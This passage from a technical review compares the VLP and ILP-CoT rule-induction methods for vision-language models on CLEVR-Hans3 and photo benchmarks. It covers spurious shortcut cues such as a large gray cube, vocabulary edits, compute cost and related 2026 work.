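Such ties should be fairly common. Each negative scene in this example has five objects besides the two that its own class requires, and each of the five has at most a 1 in 48 chance of being a large gray cube. The probability that none of the ten negatives contains one is at least (47/48)⁵⁰, or about 35%.

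Giving every word the same weight would not solve this, because the shortcut is also the shorter program. The weights made little difference on CLEVR-Hans3. They changed the five models' scores by between −4.5 and +3.8 points compared with equal weights, and the average change was close to zero.

The published scores can't show how often VLP chose the gray cube, because the query images came from the confounded split. A program that accepts every scene with a large gray cube would score at least about 92% there. Wüst and colleagues did not test VLP on the unconfounded split, where the same program would miss seven eighths of the positives.

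### Larger gains on CLEVR scenes than on photographs

VLP raised the five models' scores on CLEVR-Hans3 by 16 to 40 points. The result does not depend on random word choice, since greedy decoding gave scores between 68% and 88%.

The improvement was much smaller on photographs, averaging about 10 points across the four sets for InternVL3-8B and 2 to 3 points for each of the other models. On COCOLogic, VLP lowered Kimi-VL's score from 77.9% to 70.1%, partly because about 13% of that model's descriptions were malformed. They typically repeated the same items without closing the list.

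An exact rule can also be a disadvantage when some labels are wrong. Wüst and colleagues found many wrong labels in Bongard-OpenWorld, where VLP lowered the scores of two models. In one task about tomato dishes, a negative example clearly shows a tomato dish. A VLM prompted directly may write a loose rule that still works on most query images, whereas the search looks for a program that also fits the wrong label.

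### Asking about size

People can inspect each step of VLP, and Wüst and colleagues used this to improve two models on CLEVR-Hans3. They noticed that InternVL3-8B's programs rarely mentioned size. The words "small" and "large" were in the model's vocabulary, but it often left them out when describing individual images.

Wüst and colleagues suggest that this happened because size is relative. Whether a cube is large depends on what else is in the scene, whereas its colour does not. The prompt may also have contributed. The model was prompted for objects and their properties, but not for every property that applies, and the worked examples gave each object only one or two properties, although a CLEVR object has a colour, a size and a material.

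To correct this, they added yes-or-no questions about size to the grammar, such as whether the image contains any cube that is "relatively large in size compared to the other objects". Some questions also specify a property like color, for example whether a blue sphere is relatively large. With these questions, InternVL3's score rose to 96%.

It's unclear which InternVL3 model reached 96%. In both versions of the paper, Wüst and colleagues say they examined the 8-billion-parameter model but credit the result to the 14-billion-parameter one. They label it only "InternVL3" in the chart and don't clear this up on their project website. The two models started at 74.4% and 73.3%, so the gain was about 22 points in either case.

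The new questions made the search much easier. Every class rule in CLEVR-Hans3 consists of two conditions, and each condition corresponds to one of the new questions, such as "is there a large cube?" or "is there a small metal sphere?", so the search only had to find the right pair. The 96% therefore shows that the VLM could recognize sizes and that the search could use them, but a person had to notice that size was missing.

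Asking separate questions may also take a lot of compute. With ten objects and ten properties, there are 220 possible questions of these kinds per image, and VLP computes the VLM's answers for all example images before it starts searching. Wüst and colleagues don't report how much compute this version uses, though they say that asking about each word separately would greatly increase the number of prompts.

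### Deleting "red" and "gold"

The second edit removed a shortcut. Some programs found from Qwen3-VL's descriptions relied on the colours red and gold, which matched the examples' labels by chance. Wüst and colleagues deleted both words from the vocabulary, and the score rose by 13.3 points.

This gain equals eight of the 60 query decisions in a run. Each task has 20 query images, so a better rule for one class could account for all of it. If the old rule for class 2 classified ten images correctly by chance and the new one classified 18 correctly, the total would rise by eight.

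Deleting a word is a stricter correction than the penalties used in XIL, because no program can refer to a word that isn't in the vocabulary. It is also easier to check, since a person can read the new program. But the deleted words may have been useful for another task. Qwen3-VL probably used "gold" for yellow metal objects. If the same vocabulary had been used for class 3, which requires a small yellow sphere, deleting "gold" could have helped by making the model call these objects yellow, but it could equally have removed the colour from their descriptions.

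The person making the edit also has to recognise the false cue. A rule about red objects and gold cylinders looks arbitrary enough to make people suspicious, but "a large gray cube" looks like a reasonable rule for a CLEVR scene, and every positive example supports it. Someone who didn't know how the dataset was made would have no reason to delete "gray". The score on the confounded query images wouldn't give them one either, because the cue still works there.

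### The cost compared with reasoning models

Wüst and colleagues also compared VLP with models that reason at length before answering, running each combination once. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes or writes. The times appear to be totals for the three tasks.

| Model and method | Score | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, long reasoning | 30.0% | 46,941 | 3,112 |
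| Kimi-VL, VLP | 83.3% | 6,584 | 752 |
| Qwen3-VL, long reasoning | 46.7% | 106,922 | 6,469 |
| Qwen3-VL, VLP | 68.3% | 5,052 | 357 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 65.0% | 98,046 | 3,208 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, VLP | 68.3% | 8,058 | 262 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort, VLP | 70.0% | 84,642 | not reported |

VLP used 7 to 21 times fewer tokens than long reasoning and took 4 to 18 times less time. It was still slower than prompting a model directly without reasoning, which took 6 to 21 seconds per task. Most of VLP's time goes to describing the 40 images in each task, including both examples and queries. The search adds only ten seconds.

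For GPT-5, the savings are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The scores of 65.0%, 68.3% and 70.0% are 39, 41 and 42 correct answers out of 60. On CLEVR-Hans3, differences of one to three answers in single runs are too small to support Wüst and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and program search complement each other. The evidence from COCOLogic is a little better, with the same three set-ups scoring 78.5%, 81.8% and 84.3%.

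GPT-5 had less to gain because it was already above chance. Its descriptions may also have been no better than those of smaller models. With VLP, its average score was lower than InternVL3-8B's, and Wüst and colleagues found that model size generally had little effect on VLP's results. If a description leaves out an object's size, a model that reasons well can't make up for the omission when the search chooses the rule.

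### When the model proposes the form of the rule

Peng and colleagues divide the work differently in ILP-CoT. The name refers to inductive logic programming (ILP), a family of methods that search for logical rules, and to chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning of a language model. Given background knowledge B, an ILP system looks for a rule H such that

H ∪ B ⊨ E⁺ and H ∪ B ⊭ E⁻.

That is, the rule and the background knowledge together must imply the positive examples E⁺ but not the negative examples E⁻.

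The VLM first turns each image into logical facts, such as "this object is a cube" or "this object is large". It then proposes rules that might explain the facts. ILP-CoT keeps only the form of these rules, not their content. In an example by Peng and colleagues, the VLM proposes "dogs are blue", ILP-CoT reduces this to "? are ?", and the logic system fills in "cats are yellow". For class 1, a useful form would be "one object has properties P and Q, and another has properties R and S".

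The logic system, Metagol, then searches for facts that fit the form. If it finds no rule that fits the examples, ILP-CoT splits combined facts into single ones and asks the VLM about each one again. If that fails, the VLM drops the least relevant fifth of the properties and proposes new forms. As a last resort, ILP-CoT starts again with a new vocabulary.

This approach depends on the VLM writing its descriptions in the right form, even when their content is wrong. It also depends on which program searches for the rule. When Peng and colleagues replaced Metagol with Popper, which uses a looser description of the allowed rules, accuracy on the confounded images fell from 88.37% to 25.53%. A third system, ILASP, did not finish within five minutes, while Metagol usually took less than ten seconds.

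ILP-CoT used the same small VLM, Qwen-7B, that scored a little above 50% with direct prompting, where chance is 33.3%.

| Method | Confounded validation images | Unconfounded test images | Gap (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, direct prompting | 54.76% | 51.60% | 3.2 | 15% |
| Qwen-7B with ILP-CoT | 88.37% | 81.85% | 6.5 | 12% |
| NEUMANN, pretrained on CLEVR | 96.67% | 97.43% | −0.8 | none |

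These scores are not directly comparable with VLP's. ILP-CoT used the three-class test described earlier, in which the rule for each class is decided by a vote across 60 groups of five images, while VLP had only 20 examples per task.

The vote may explain how ILP-CoT did so well with such unreliable proposals. In tasks with one true rule, nearly all of the VLM's proposals contained errors, and ILP-CoT corrected only about 15% of them. At that rate, about nine of the 60 groups would produce the right rule, which could be enough to win if the other groups all made different mistakes. A vote filters out coincidences that vary from group to group. But every group of class 1 images contains the planted cue, in five large gray cubes, so a rule that includes "gray" could also win.

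Peng and colleagues also tested ILP-CoT on generated pictures with rules such as "a golden dog and a cat are playing together". They gave GPT-4o five positive and five negative images per task and asked human raters to judge the rules. The raters considered 63% of the rules from ILP-CoT completely correct, compared with 34% from step-by-step prompting and 14% from direct prompting. Direct prompting reached 38% without the negative images, so including them made its results worse, perhaps because the model added exceptions to account for them. A logic system can instead reject any rule that a negative image satisfies.

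### What the remaining gap may mean

ILP-CoT's score fell 6.5 points when the planted cues no longer predicted the class. This drop is unlikely to be sampling noise if Peng and colleagues used all 2,250 images in each split, because the standard error would be about 1 point. If they used 300 images from each split, the standard error would be almost 3 points, and the evidence for a real drop would be much weaker.

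The gap is too small for ILP-CoT to have strictly required gray. If it recognised all three classes equally well on the validation images, a class 1 rule that accepted only gray cubes would have lowered the average by about 26 points, and a class 2 rule that accepted only metal spheres would have lowered it by about 15 points.

However, the VLM translates Metagol's rules into ordinary language and applies them itself, so loose application could hide a shortcut, as it could with direct prompting. If the rule for class 1 requires a gray cube, an image with a red cube may still fit that rule better than the other two. The gap would then come only from images that seemed to fit another class's rule better.

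Alternatively, most of the winning rules may have been correct, and the VLM may sometimes have relied on gray for another reason, perhaps because facts about size were missing. Peng and colleagues found that their VLM often omitted facts. ILP-CoT corrected all of the wrong facts but recovered only 13% to 46% of the missing ones.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations without another VLM. ILP-CoT writes its rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and CLEVR-Hans comes with a record of every scene. Running the winning rules on the test images' records would show whether the rules require gray.

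### Relations and missing words

A search can only use what the descriptions contain, so it cannot find the rule for class 2 if the VLM never mentions material. Wüst and colleagues compared the vocabulary in each task with the words in the true rule, using GPT-4o to judge whether the terms matched. VLP tended to do better on datasets where the vocabulary covered more of the rule. Coverage was worst on Bongard-RWR, where VLP also scored lowest.

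VLP's descriptions also omit spatial relations, listing objects and their properties but not where the objects are relative to one another. This omission doesn't matter for CLEVR-Hans3, but one class in CLEVR-Hans7 requires a cyan object in front of two red ones, and others depend on which half of the picture contains the objects. Wüst and colleagues did not test VLP on CLEVR-Hans7.

New relations may be fairly easy to add. For two classic puzzles about triangles and circles, Wüst and colleagues showed GPT-5 the existing grammar and ten images, and asked for five new functions. GPT-5 added "left of", "above" and "below", among others, and VLP then solved both puzzles. Two puzzles are too few to show that this works in general. Adding functions also increases the number of possible programs, and so the number of rules that fit 20 examples by accident.

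### Work in 2026

No one appears to have independently replicated VLP or ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans. Steinmann and colleagues found that combining perception with rule induction remains difficult on photographs when there are few examples. They used 24 images per rule to train classifiers that work from recognised concepts, and the scores were low and unstable.

Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, give the language model a larger role. Given a possible rule for a Bongard problem, the model writes a program with adjustable numbers, and Bayesian optimisation then finds values that fit the images. Fitting the numbers this way could help with properties such as size, because the VLM wouldn't have to decide for each picture how big an object must be to count as large.

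Finding the rule remains difficult for newer systems. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of long visual puzzles for AI agents, includes tasks in which the agent has to discover a rule from a few examples. It reports only five correct answers in 870 attempts at these tasks, across 29 combinations of model and settings. In a follow-up test, a hint that explained the mechanism raised accuracy on these tasks from 0% to 85.2%, so the agents could carry out most of the rules once they knew them. The hint helped less with logic puzzles, where accuracy reached only 22.2%, partly because the agents tended to try every possibility instead of ruling some out.

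Other work changes where the examples come from. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests agents on active concept induction, where the learner can seek out informative examples instead of relying on a fixed set. *RuleForge* trains a VLM on 108,797 visual puzzles to write programs that generate new scenes from a rule. Either ability could help with the gray cube. A system that could ask for the label of a scene with a large red cube and a large cylinder would get evidence that is missing from the confounded split.
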